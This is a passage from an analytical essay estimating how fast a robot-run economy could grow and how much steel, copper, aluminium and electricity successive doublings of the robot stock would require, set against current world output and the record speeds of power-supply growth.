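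Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the emergency case and the case without stops. Running the whole economy without stops would require cranes and excavators to work roughly four times as long as they do now, with no extra time for repairs. American construction workers average about 40 hours a week and miners 46. Binder also assumes machines wear out at the same rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would drop by about 0.025 and the rate without stops by about 0.09.

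He also deducts for costlier extraction of minerals and fuels and for construction lags, which lowers the emergency rate to 0.59 and the rate without stops to 0.95. The doubling times are then 1.2 years and nine months. If people also consumed part of the output, as a standard economic model of saving predicts, the rates would be 0.32 and 0.57, with doubling times of 2.2 and 1.2 years.

The one-year doubling time that Kokotajlo and colleagues give their robot zones is well within these ranges, as is Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a year or less, which covered only manufacturers. Binder also counted the manufacturers' suppliers and still got about a year. But his rate applies to an economy that already has the right proportions, which the zones would not have in 2028.

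### The mix of output

At maximum growth, the economy produces a very different mix of goods from today's. The table gives shares of the total dollar output of all industries. This total counts the steel in a machine twice, once when the mill sells it and again as part of the machine's price.

| Industry | Share at maximum growth (%) | Share today (%) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 19.5 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
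| Machinery | 17.1 | 1.1 | 16 |
| Primary metals | 6.7 | 0.6 | 11 |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Electronics | 6.4 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Motor vehicles | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Robots | 1.4 | – | – |
| Data centres | 0.5 | – | – |

Machinery's share is 12 times that of robots, and the share of primary metals (steel, aluminium, copper and others, as they leave the mill or smelter) is nearly five times that of robots. Binder warns against taking the dollar shares too literally, because prices would change a great deal, and considers the multiples more informative.

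These shares allow a rough estimate of the economy needed to build the million robots a month in *AI 2027*. Twelve million robots a year at $30,000 each cost $360 billion. If that is 1.4 per cent of output, the whole economy produces about $26 trillion a year, close to three-quarters of what all US industries produced in 2017. Its output of primary metals would be about eight times the American figure. The United States made some 82 million tonnes of steel in 2017, so if steel kept its share of primary metals, the robot economy would need about 670 million tonnes a year. That is 56 tonnes for every robot built, compared with about 12 kilograms in the robot itself.

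The figure applies only after the early doublings, once existing steelworks and machine shops can no longer supply the robots.

### How far the rates can be trusted

To check whether the result is peculiar to the United States, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He left out Ireland, where multinational companies book profits that inflate output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data looked faulty. Across the other 16, the rate averages 0.54 a year, the same as for the United States on these tables, and ranges from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France. The coarser tables seem to understate the rate somewhat, since the detailed American tables give 0.61.

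So the result holds across rich countries with similar industries. The check does not include China, which makes more than half of the world's steel and most of today's humanoids.

The most important assumption is that every industry keeps its 2017 mix of inputs. That mix suits expensive workers and cheap capital, and a robot economy would have the reverse. In a sequel, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, Binder removes the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that exist only because people work there, and allows factories to use shorter-lived equipment and more labour-intensive methods. His central estimate for the maximum growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. He also applies the method to old American tables and finds that the free-labour rate has more than halved since 1947. Over that time, factories replaced workers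 with machinery, so they now need more capital for each dollar of output. Cheap robots would make it profitable to reverse some of this.

I expect the removal of offices to hold up better than the rest, and Binder is also most confident in it. We can't tell from the tables how much cheaper engineers could make a blast furnace or a rolling mill by letting it wear out sooner. That has to be worked out for each piece of equipment.

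Measuring in dollars introduces another kind of error, because a dollar entry tracks tonnes or kilowatt-hours only if all buyers get about the same product at about the same price. The capital data are also much coarser than the purchase data. They cover about 70 industries, so each of the 398 detailed industries is assigned the average for its group. A chip factory therefore gets the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry, although chip factories are among the most expensive plants in the world. If chips were the bottleneck, this kind of calculation could easily miss it.

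Finally, Binder treats the economy as closed. The United States imports nearly all of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but the calculation in effect has Americans produce whatever they now import, by American methods. This assumption is reasonable for a world economy or a large alliance. A special economic zone in one country could grow faster for a while by importing steel and machines, as Kokotajlo and colleagues assume, but its growth could stall if a supplier refused to sell.

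### The metal behind one worker

Industrial ecologists have measured how much metal rich countries have in use, which gives a second estimate that does not depend on dollars. The most thorough figures for steel are in *Steel All Over the World*, by Pauliuk, Wang and Müller. They added up each country's steel production and net imports from as early as 1700 to 2008, then subtracted the steel in products that had reached the end of their lives. They assumed average lifetimes of 75 years for buildings and infrastructure, 30 for machinery, 20 for vehicles and 15 for appliances and other products.

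In countries that industrialised long ago, the stock levels off at about 13 tonnes per person, give or take 2. About 10 tonnes are in construction, 1.3 in machinery, 1.5 in transport and 0.6 in appliances and containers. Conway's *The Best Datapoint of All* uses the same research and gives 13.8 tonnes for the United States, 13.4 for the United Kingdom and 11.9 for Germany. Local inventories that count buildings, bridges and cars one by one tend to give lower figures, such as around 9 tonnes in Connecticut, so 13 may be somewhat high.

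Comparable estimates for other metals in rich countries usually range from 140 to 300 kilograms of copper per person and from 350 to 500 kilograms of aluminium. The copper range can be checked against Binder's estimate that about 800 million tonnes of copper have ever been mined, nearly all of it still in use. That is a little under 100 kilograms for each person alive, and rich countries presumably have two or three times the average.

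Most of this metal serves people at home, so we have to separate out the part used in production to estimate what a robot economy needs. Take a rich country of 100 million people, half of whom have jobs. Suppose a fifth of the employed, 10 million, work in farming, mining, manufacturing, construction, power supply and freight. These workers use all the machinery and, at a guess, a third of the steel in construction and transport. The rest is in houses, shops, schools and private cars.

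| Use of steel | In use per person (tonnes) | Share serving industry | Per industrial worker (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 10 | one-third | 33 |
| Machinery | 1.3 | all | 13 |
| Transport | 1.5 | one-third | 5 |
| Appliances and containers | 0.6 | none | 0 |
| Total | 13.4 | | 51 |

Industry therefore has about 50 tonnes of steel in use per worker. The figure would be 35 tonnes if only a sixth of construction steel served industry, and 68 if half did. Applying the one-third share to copper and aluminium gives about two-thirds of a tonne of copper and 1.3 tonnes of aluminium per worker.

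Concrete, sand and gravel weigh far more. *Global end-use inventory of the anthropogenic mass* (Matitia, 2022) cites an estimate of 1,100 billion tonnes for everything people have made and still use, or about 140 tonnes per person worldwide. If a third of that served industry too, there would be nearly 500 tonnes of material per industrial worker. The estimates here leave out concrete because it takes much less energy per tonne to make than metal and its ingredients are common.

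### From a worker to a robot

Binder's robot does the work of four employees, but it does not always need four times as much equipment, because the equipment can also run without stopping. A workshop that now runs one shift could make about four times as much with the same lathes. Steelworks, smelters and power stations already run day and night, so they would have to be four times as large to make four times as much.

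The growth rates show roughly how these cases average out. With free labour, the rate rises from 0.61 at today's hours to 0.85 in an emergency and 1.38 with nonstop operation, so the same capital yields about 1.4 or a little over 2 times as much. Producing four workers' output then takes the capital of about three workers in the emergency case, or about two in the nonstop case. At 50 tonnes per worker, one robot would need 100 to 150 tonnes of steel in the capital it works with.

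The estimate from the mix of output was 56 tonnes of steel for each new robot. The two estimates use different data and differ by a factor of two or three, which seems acceptable for such rough arithmetic. UBTech's founder says his industry's robots now work at half human speed, and a robot that slow would need only half as much plant to keep it busy. I use 100 tonnes per robot, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026) reports that new products used 209 kilograms of steel per person worldwide in 2025, so equipping one robot would take a year's steel for nearly 500 people.

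On the wide account, electricity use grows in a similar way. American industry uses about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of nearly 5 kilowatts for each of its roughly 24 million workers in farming, mining, manufacturing and construction. Working longer hours does little to reduce the electricity needed for the same output, because a tonne of aluminium takes as much electricity at night as by day. Industry would therefore use about 19 kilowatts for each robot that does the work of four people, and more in an economy that makes 11 times its usual share of metals.

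| For one robot | Robot alone | With its computing | With its share of industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 12 kg | – | about 100 t |
| Aluminium | 20 kg | – | about 3 t |
| Copper | 5 kg | about 20 kg | about 1.5 t |
| Average electric power | 0.3–1 kW | 0.7–1.4 kW | about 20 kW |

The middle column leaves out the robot factory, which by the Shanghai figures would add less than the robot's own weight.

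### Metal per megawatt

The stock figures describe countries that get most of their energy from coal, oil and gas. A robot economy that ran on sunlight or wind would need more metal. The table uses round numbers from the range engineering inventories usually give for plants built today, and they could easily be off by a third. The last three columns divide by the load factor, the average output as a share of the maximum, to give the metal needed per megawatt delivered.

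| Source | Steel (t per MW of capacity) | Aluminium | Copper | Load factor | Steel (t per MW delivered) | Aluminium | Copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm | 60 | 10 | 3 | 20% | 300 | 50 | 15 |
| Onshore wind | 120 | 1 | 3 | 35% | 340 | 3 | 9 |
| Gas plant | 40 | under 1 | 1 | 60% | 67 | under 2 | 2 |

The oil company ADNOC, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, gives ratios that agree with these. It says a wind turbine contains about three times as much steel as a gas plant of the same capacity, and that matching one megawatt of gas takes two to four megawatts of solar.

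Supplying 19 kilowatts per robot would take almost 6 tonnes of steel, about a tonne of aluminium and 300 kilograms of copper with solar panels, or little more than a tonne of steel and 30 kilograms of copper with gas plants. The choice makes little difference to a steel total of 100 tonnes, but solar panels would add about a third to the aluminium total and a fifth to the copper total. Batteries for the night would require more material, as would generating electricity to replace the fuel that industry now burns directly. Binder estimates that full electrification would raise electricity demand by 42 per cent.

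The grid may need more copper and aluminium than the power stations. A widely quoted estimate is that the world's grids contain about 150 million tonnes of copper and 210 million tonnes of aluminium. Average electricity demand was about 3 terawatts when the estimate was made, which gives 50 tonnes of copper and 70 tonnes of aluminium per megawatt of average demand. A solar farm contains less than a third as much copper and about 70 per cent as much aluminium for each megawatt it delivers. Much of the grid's metal is in the thin local cables to houses and shops. A robot economy with smelters and factories next to its power stations could avoid most of those cables.

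The extra equipment slows growth as well. In the emergency case with robots and computing, Binder's growth rate is 0.79 a year with today's mostly fossil-fuelled power. It falls to 0.50 with nuclear plants and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* explains why by calculating how long each industry needs to produce enough to replace its own capital, including everything its suppliers contribute. Excluding capital that serves only human workers, this takes about 10 days for computing, 18 days for steel and a month for today's power stations. It takes 19 months for a power industry made of solar farms. No other industry takes nearly as long, so the solar farms would limit how fast everything else could grow.

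That figure is for present-day panels, which manufacturers build to last 25 years. In the same work, Binder sketches a solar system designed to last one year, with thin panels, a type of cell that industry does not yet make on a large scale, and as little material as possible in the wires and storage. Supplying 18 terawatts, roughly the world's total energy use today, would take 495 million tonnes of iron and 15.9 million tonnes of copper. That is 28 tonnes of iron and 0.9 tonnes of copper per megawatt, a small fraction of what today's solar farms need. Nobody has built such a system, and every part would need replacing after a year. A robot economy that doubled every year would therefore build as much to replace worn-out equipment as to expand. Replacement would take only a small share of production if the power supply doubled every few months, the case Binder designed the system for.

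## What would be needed after three, five or ten doublings?

If 10 million robots are at work and their number keeps doubling, there will be 80 million after three doublings, 320 million after five and 10.24 billion after ten, which is more than one for every person alive today.

Ten million is a round number that roughly fits the forecasts. In *AI 2027*, factories reach 12 million robots a year at the end of 2028. Denain and Rivière are more cautious, partly because they assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion. They think that if demand exploded at the end of 2027, factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The 10 million here are general-purpose machines that each do the work of about four people. They don't include robot vacuum cleaners, which make up most of the 33 million wheeled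 robots produced in 2025.

### What the world makes now

The world produced 1,849 million tonnes (Mt) of crude steel in 2025 and used 1,718 Mt of finished steel products, according to worldsteel. The per-robot figures are for finished metal, so they should be compared with the 1,718 Mt. Steel output is slightly lower than in 2020, and S&P Global reports that it fell another 0.7 per cent year on year in the first half of 2026.

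*Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a yearly summary by the US Geological Survey, estimates that mines produced 23 Mt of copper in 2025 and refineries 29 Mt. Mine output is the better yardstick because refineries also process scrap, which a fast-growing robot economy would have little of. *Aluminum* (Merrill, 2026), from the same series, estimates that smelters made 74 Mt of new aluminium and could have made 79.7 Mt at full capacity. The International Aluminium Institute counted 73.78 Mt, according to Mysteel's *IAI* (2026).

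Electricity statistics agree less well. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), the standard yearly survey from the energy research group Ember, puts the 2025 total at 31,779 terawatt-hours (TWh), as quoted by Switchgear Magazine. The Energy Institute counted 32,202 TWh of generation, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* gives only 28,600 TWh of consumption, probably because it leaves out grid losses and the power stations' own use. The highest and lowest figures differ by less than a fifth of a doubling. The calculations below use Ember's total, which is an average of 3.63 terawatts.

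### One figure worked through

After three doublings, the stock is 80 million robots. On the wide account, each needs about 100 tonnes of steel in the plants, machines and vehicles behind it, or 8,000 Mt in total. Steelworks have to supply half of that, 4,000 Mt, during the third doubling, when the stock grows from 40 to 80 million. If the doubling takes a year, that is 2.3 times what the world used in 2025. If it takes six months, the steel has to be supplied at a rate of 8,000 Mt a year, or 4.7 times the 2025 figure. With a range of 50 to 150 tonnes per robot, the one-year figure would be between 1.2 and 3.5 times.

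For every metal, average annual demand during a doubling is half the cumulative tonnage reached by the end of it if the doubling time is one year, and equal to that tonnage if it is six months. By the end of each doubling, the annual rate is 39 per cent above this average. The power needed to run the robots depends on the size of the stock, regardless of how fast it grew.

The middle account also needs a figure for the robot factory. The Shanghai car plant suggests about 40 kilograms of factory for each 60-kilogram robot made per year. The target output of Agility Robotics' humanoid plant, as marked down by Denain and Rivière, implies about one square metre of floor per robot made per year, much like a car factory. The frame of a large industrial shed weighs very roughly 50 kilograms per square metre, so the two estimates roughly agree. The table allows 50 kilograms of steel for robot and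 factory together, which is generous, since much of a factory is concrete.

The table gives cumulative totals at the central coefficients. Metals are in Mt and power is in gigawatts, with TWh per year in brackets. Each total is proportional to its coefficient, so it has the same relative range. The ranges for steel on the narrow and middle accounts, and for power on the wide account, are guesses.

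| Account and resource | Per robot (range) | 20 million | 80 million | 320 million | 1.28 billion | 10.24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: power | 1 kW (0.3–1) | 20 (175) | 80 (700) | 320 (2,800) | 1,280 (11,200) | 10,240 (89,700) |
| Narrow: steel | 12 kg (6–24) | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 123 |
| Narrow: aluminium | 20 kg (17–25) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 26 | 205 |
| Narrow: copper | 5 kg (4–8) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 51 |
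| Middle: power | 1.4 kW (0.7–4.7) | 28 (245) | 112 (980) | 448 (3,900) | 1,790 (15,700) | 14,300 (126,000) |
| Middle: steel | 50 kg (30–100) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 512 |
| Middle: aluminium | 20 kg (17–25) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 26 | 205 |
| Middle: copper | 20 kg (18–160) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 26 | 205 |
| Wide: power | 20 kW (10–40) | 400 (3,500) | 1,600 (14,000) | 6,400 (56,000) | 25,600 (224,000) | 205,000 (1.8 million) |
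| Wide: steel | 100 t (50–150) | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 1,024,000 |
| Wide: aluminium | 3 t (2–5) | 60 | 240 | 960 | 3,840 | 30,700 |
| Wide: copper | 1.5 t (1–3) | 30 | 120 | 480 | 1,920 | 15,400 |

The next table shows the doubling during which demand first exceeds the world's 2025 output, if the robot stock doubles every year. If it doubles every six months, demand for each metal exceeds that output one doubling sooner, and demand for electricity does so during the same doubling. Both dates come much sooner, since nine doublings of six months take four and a half years, while ten doublings of one year take ten years.

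| Resource | World output in 2025 | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 31,779 TWh | 9th | 9th | 5th |
| Aluminium | 74 Mt | 10th | 10th | 3rd |
| Copper | 23 Mt | 10th | 8th | 2nd |
| Finished steel | 1,718 Mt | 15th | 13th | 2nd |

### The robots alone

On the narrow account, electricity is the first of the four to exceed today's world output, but not until the ninth doubling, when there are 5 billion robots. At 1 kilowatt each, the 320 million robots after five doublings draw 320 gigawatts, just under 9 per cent of current world generation. After seven doublings, more than a billion robots draw 35 per cent. After ten, they draw 10 terawatts, 2.8 times current generation.

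Aluminium and copper cross that threshold one doubling later. If the tenth doubling lasts a year, it takes 102 Mt of aluminium and 26 Mt of copper. It needs only 61 Mt of steel, less than 4 per cent of present use. The embodied energy is a larger share of present use but still manageable. Building 5 billion robots in a year at 17 gigajoules each would take 87 exajoules (billion gigajoules), about 15 per cent of the world's current total of roughly 570.

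Some materials produced in smaller quantities would run short much earlier. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts world production of rare earths at about 390,000 tonnes of oxide in 2024. Perhaps a quarter of that is neodymium and praseodymium, which make up most of the rare earth in a magnet. A robot with 3.5 kilograms of magnets needs a little over a kilogram of the two metals, so today's mines could supply about 80 million robots a year if no other product used these metals. That many robots would be built during the fourth doubling. Battery materials would be next, with robots taking the whole yearly supply of both lithium and cobalt during the eighth doubling, based on Adamas Intelligence's estimates for 10 billion humanoids, which seem to include spare packs.

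If we count only the robots themselves, there is therefore enough bulk metal and electricity for several hundred million machines, and magnets are the main concern.

### Adding computers and factories

Copper becomes the first limit once the computers are counted. A robot and its share of a data centre need about 20 kilograms of copper, compared with 5 for the robot alone, so the eighth doubling takes 26 Mt in a year, slightly more than all the world's mines produced in 2025. At 1.4 kilowatts per robot, the stock at the end of that doubling also draws 99 per cent of today's electricity output, so demand almost reaches that limit one doubling earlier than the ninth, where the table puts it.

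Both results depend on how much computing a robot needs, which is the least certain number in the three accounts. At Binder's central figure, the 320 million robots of the fifth doubling need about 10 million servers holding 80 million H100 chips. If robots needed ten times as much computing, the copper crossing would come at the fifth doubling instead of the eighth, but chip factories would probably reach capacity long before copper ran short.

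The need for factory space grows quickly too, though factories use little metal. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the 160 million robots of the fifth doubling in one year would take 320 such plants, and the eighth doubling would take more than 2,500. If the stock doubled every six months instead, twice as many plants would be needed, because each would have half as long to build its robots.

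### Adding the whole robot economy

On the wide account, the first doubling, from 10 to 20 million robots, requires 1,000 Mt of steel if each doubling takes a year. That is 58 per cent of present world use, and the shares for aluminium and copper are 41 and 65 per cent. During the second doubling, copper demand exceeds today's output by 30 per cent and steel demand by 16 per cent. Copper nominally reaches its limit first, but the coefficients are uncertain by a factor of two, so it is fairer to treat the two as tied. Demand for aluminium exceeds today's output during the third doubling, and demand for electricity during the fifth.

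By Merrill's figures, the world's aluminium smelters have 5.7 Mt of unused capacity. That is enough for the bodies of 285 million robots, but for fewer than 2 million robots if the aluminium for their supporting industry is included.

Electricity comes last on this list partly because steelworks get most of their energy from coal. Steelmaking uses about 21 gigajoules per tonne of crude steel, according to worldsteel, so making the 100 tonnes behind one robot takes about 2,100 gigajoules, over 120 times as much as making the robot itself. In a one-year fifth doubling, steelmaking would use 335 exajoules, and the electricity for all 320 million robots and their industry would add 200. These figures overlap a little because steelworks also use electricity, but together they come close to the 570 exajoules the world now uses in a year. The robots and their industry would therefore match today's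 total energy use at about the same doubling as they match today's electricity use.

Later doublings soon exceed anything in industrial history. Worldsteel's production series adds up to roughly 67 billion tonnes of steel since 1950. In the wide account, the robot stock needs 32 billion tonnes after five doublings, about half of that, and 128 billion after seven. After ten doublings it needs a trillion tonnes of steel and a power supply of 205 terawatts, more than ten times the world's present energy use of all kinds. The last columns are not a forecast. Robots equal to 40 billion workers would be very unlikely to still use the plant designs of the early twenty-first century, and long before then the coefficients would have changed or the growth would have stopped.

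Replacing copper with aluminium would reduce the need for copper but bring forward a shortage of aluminium. Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute for copper in power cable and electrical equipment, and an aluminium conductor weighs about half as much as a copper one that carries the same current. Replacing all 1.5 tonnes of copper per robot would therefore take another 0.75 tonnes of aluminium, for a total of 3.75 tonnes. Aluminium demand would then pass today's output during the second doubling instead of the third. The substitution might still be worthwhile, because aluminium ore is plentiful and the bottleneck would be smelters and electricity.

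### Existing plants and single countries

These wide-account figures assume new plant for every new robot, but existing plant could be used first. If about half of the steel made since 1950 is still in use, and industry has the same share of it as in the earlier example of a rich country, the world's industry contains some 13 billion tonnes of steel. At 100 tonnes per robot, that would be enough for about 130 million robots.

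People would still want cars, food and electricity, so the robot economy could hardly take over all existing industry. If it took over plant for 50 million robots, the first two doublings would need no new plant. The third, from 40 to 80 million robots, would need new plant for 30 million, or 3,000 Mt of steel. Even if the robots took over all existing industry, the fourth doubling would need 3,000 Mt. Starting from existing industry therefore delays the point at which steel demand exceeds today's use from the second doubling to the third or fourth. Demand then rises more steeply, because the next doubling needs new plant for every robot it adds. If the robots started with plant for 50 million, steel demand for new plant would go from zero in the second doubling to 1.7 times today's steel use in the third and 4.7 times in the fourth.

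The estimate probably overstates what existing industrial plant could contribute, because much of it makes consumer goods and is in the wrong places or proportions for building machines.

World totals overstate what any single country could supply. The United States made 82 Mt of steel in 2025 and China made 961 Mt, so the 1,000 Mt needed for the first doubling would take about 12 years of American output but only one year of Chinese output. The doubling also needs 15 Mt of copper, while China's refineries produce 14 Mt a year and American refineries less than 1 Mt. China would have to import most of the ore, since its own mines yield only 1.8 Mt a year. Merrill puts American aluminium smelting at 0.66 Mt a year, which is too little for the bodies of the 40 million robots in the third doubling. An American robot economy would depend on imported metal from the beginning, except perhaps during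 its first two doublings on the narrow account.

### Which assumptions matter most

Changing a coefficient or the starting stock by a factor of two moves a crossing by one doubling, and a factor of ten moves it by a little over three. The table shows the doubling during which demand for some resource first exceeds its 2025 output when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same, again with a one-year doubling time.

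| Assumption | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 9th (electricity) | 8th (copper) | 2nd (copper, steel) |
| Robot body draws 0.3 kW | 10th (aluminium, copper) | 8th (copper) | 2nd (copper, steel) |
| Ten times the computing | 9th (electricity) | 5th (copper) | 2nd (copper, steel) |
| Half the supporting capital | 9th (electricity) | 8th (copper) | 3rd (copper, steel) |
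| A tenth of the supporting capital | 9th (electricity) | 8th (copper) | 5th (copper, electricity) |
| Starting stock of 1 million | 12th (electricity) | 12th (copper, electricity) | 5th (copper) |
| Starting stock of 100 million | 6th (electricity) | 5th (copper, electricity) | 1st (all three metals, electricity) |

On the narrow account, a robot's running power determines whether demand for electricity or for metals passes today's output first. At 0.3 kilowatts per robot, electricity demand doesn't pass today's output until the eleventh doubling, after aluminium and copper. On the wide account, the robot itself uses at most a twentieth of the 20 kilowatts, so a more efficient robot would hardly change the total. The electricity use of the industry behind it matters more. If that were 10 kilowatts per robot, as it might be for robots that work at half human speed, electricity demand would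 pass today's output at the sixth doubling. At 40 kilowatts, which an economy with many smelters could reach, it would do so at the fourth.

The supporting capital per robot has the largest effect on the steel and copper totals, and optimists and sceptics disagree about it most. Halving it would allow only one more doubling of the robot stock with the same amount of metal. Cutting it to a tenth, from 100 tonnes of steel per robot to 10, would allow about three. Denser scheduling alone can't achieve that cut, because the 100-tonne figure already assumes that plants run day and night. Heavy industry would need lighter, shorter-lived equipment throughout, and replacing it more often would use up part of the saving.

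The choice of what to count toward each robot matters more than any change in these assumptions. For steel, counting 100 tonnes per robot instead of 12 kilograms moves the crossing 13 doublings earlier, while a tenfold error in the starting stock moves it by three or four. People who disagree about whether metal will limit robots may agree on every coefficient but be counting different things.

A smaller starting stock delays the point at which demand exceeds current world use, but does not change the scale at which this happens. At 100 tonnes of steel each, 17 million new robots a year would need all the finished steel the world now uses. The equivalent is 15 million robots a year for copper and 25 million for aluminium. On the narrow account, which counts only the metal in the robots themselves, the same aluminium would be enough for 3.7 billion. *AI 2027* has 12 million robots a year being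 built before the first doubling is complete. Once existing plant had no room for more robots, equipping that many a year would take 70 per cent of the world's steel, or about 40 per cent at the 56 tonnes per robot implied by Binder's mix of industries.

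## How fast can electricity supply grow?

A growing robot stock would have to rely mainly on new electricity supply, because existing power stations already have customers. Electricity may therefore be more urgent than it seemed on the wide account, where it appeared the least urgent of the four resources because robots and the industry behind them would not use more than the world's current output until the fifth doubling. The world adds little new supply in a year. According to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), which reports Ember's figures, world demand rose by 849 TWh in 2025, or 2.8 per cent, which is an average of 97 gigawatts.

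The table shows how many robots that growth would power if all of it went to them. It also shows when a stock that starts at 10 million and doubles every year would need more than that growth in a single year.

| Account | Power per robot | Robots that 97 GW would supply | Doubling in which new demand passes 97 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 kW | 97 million | 5th |
| Middle | 1.4 kW | 69 million | 4th |
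| Wide | 20 kW | 4.8 million | 1st |

On the wide account, going from 10 to 20 million robots takes 200 gigawatts, about twice what the world added in 2025. Supply could grow faster than it did that year, because builders were only meeting customers' demand. Some countries have at times built much faster.

### The fastest growth on record

The figures below are rounded from national statistics, and the Soviet ones are official claims.

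| Country and period | Yearly output, start to end (TWh) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1928–1940 | 5 to 48 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| South Korea, 1961–1970 | 1.8 to 9.2 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| South Korea, 1970–1980 | 9.2 to 37 | 15% | 5.0 years |
| China, 2000–2010 | 1,360 to 4,210 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| United States, 1939–1944 | 160 to 280 | 12% | 6.2 years |
| United States, 1950–1970 | 330 to 1,540 | 8% | 9.0 years |

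The Soviet Union and South Korea started from tiny systems. One large nuclear reactor today produces about 8 TWh a year, more than either country generated in the first year shown. China is the best precedent for a large system. It tripled its output in the 2000s, mostly by building coal plants. American wartime growth came more from running existing power stations for longer hours than from building new ones. None of these systems came close to doubling in one year, or even in the year and a half that Binder's model implies for an automated economy on solar power.

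Growth is slower now. The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts that electricity demand in India will rise by 7 per cent in 2026, a rate that would double it in 10 years. At the IEA's forecast rates of 5.5 per cent for China and 3.6 per cent for the world, doubling would take 13 and 20 years. American demand is growing by close to 2 per cent a year, which would double it in about 35 years. This follows 15 years in which demand in rich countries hardly grew.

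### China's record year

China comes closest today to building power supply at the speed the scenarios need. It added 315 gigawatts of solar panels and 119 gigawatts of wind turbines in 2025, according to official statistics in pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Total generating capacity rose by 16.1 per cent to 3.89 terawatts, and solar capacity rose by 35.4 per cent. At these rates, total capacity would double in 4.6 years and solar capacity in 2.3. China's electricity consumption grew by only 5 per cent, to 10,368 TWh, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), and would take 14 years to double at that rate.

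Part of the gap comes from the low load factor of solar panels. The world installed a record 647 gigawatts of panels in 2025, by Ember's count in TaiyangNews' *Ember*, and solar output grew by about 640 TWh. Each new gigawatt therefore yielded roughly 1 TWh a year, an average of 11 per cent of its capacity and little more than half the 20 per cent load factor of a well-placed solar farm. If China's new panels yield the same and its new wind turbines run at a quarter of their capacity, the plants it built in 2025 should produce about 575 TWh a year. Consumption grew by about 500 TWh that year, so coal plants could run for fewer hours.

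An output of 575 TWh a year averages 66 gigawatts, enough for 47 million robots on the middle account but only 3.3 million on the wide one. On the wide account, the first doubling from 10 million robots would require three Chinese building programmes of that size in one year. The next doubling would require six, and the one after that twelve.

China could also run its existing power stations more. The thermal ones, most of which burn coal, have a capacity of just over 1,500 gigawatts, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), and run at roughly half of that on average. Raising the average to 80 per cent would yield another 450 gigawatts. That would power a Chinese robot economy through the first doubling and more than half of the second without new power stations, if mines could deliver the coal. Many of these stations are already busy at the evening peak, so the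 new factories would have to pause then or have their own batteries. Even so, unused capacity is probably the quickest source of power for the early doublings, as it was for the United States during the war.

### From application to first output

Building a power plant often takes less time than expanding the grid to serve it. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) gives 1 to 5 years for a solar or wind project and 1 to 3 years for a data centre, but 5 to 15 years for planning, permitting and completing new grid infrastructure. Crews can often build a solar farm in about a year because they repeat a few operations thousands of times.

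In the United States, a developer who wants to connect a large power plant must apply to the grid operator and join a queue. The operator studies whether nearby lines and substations can carry the extra power and what it would cost to strengthen them. If both sides accept the terms, they sign an interconnection agreement, which the plant needs before it can connect. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of a July 2026 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the median time from application to agreement in 2025 was well over three years, and the median time to commercial operation was more than five.

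The queues held 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage at the end of 2025, well over the capacity of all the country's power stations. Most of it will never be built. By the end of 2025, 13 per cent of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was running, and developers had withdrawn 75 per cent. More than 40 per cent withdraw even after signing an agreement. Some applications were speculative, since a developer can apply for several sites and keep the best, so the size of the queues overstates both the coming supply and the difficulty of connecting it. The queues have also started to shrink. Developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts in 2025, and several grid operators signed agreements for record amounts, including more than 30 gigawatts each in California and Texas.

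New high-voltage lines take longer still, seven years or more according to the IEA, but some ways of increasing the capacity of existing lines are quicker. Operators can measure the weather along a line and load it more heavily when wind or cold air cools it, which adds 20 to 30 per cent to its capacity and takes one to two years to set up. Replacing the wires with better ones adds 50 to 100 per cent in three to four years, and raising the voltage adds 100 to 200 per cent in four to seven years. Engineers can apply these two larger upgrades to only 1 to 5 per cent of the world's grids.

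Much of the quick gain comes from contracts in which new customers agree to cut back at busy times. Grids are built for the busiest hours and have spare capacity the rest of the time, so operators can connect these customers sooner. The IEA estimates that such contracts could connect 750 to 900 of the more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects now stuck in queues worldwide, and that technical upgrades could connect another 450 to 700. These terms would suit a robot economy poorly, because Binder's faster growth rates require plants to run almost without a break, and a smelter or steelworks that must stop at peak hours produces less from the same equipment.

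### Transformers and turbines

Every power station and large factory also needs transformers, which change voltage. Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025, reported in Power Magazine, found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units, which raise a power station's output to the voltage of the grid. By May 2026, the consultancy PwC was reporting waits of up to four years for the largest units, according to pv magazine (2026).

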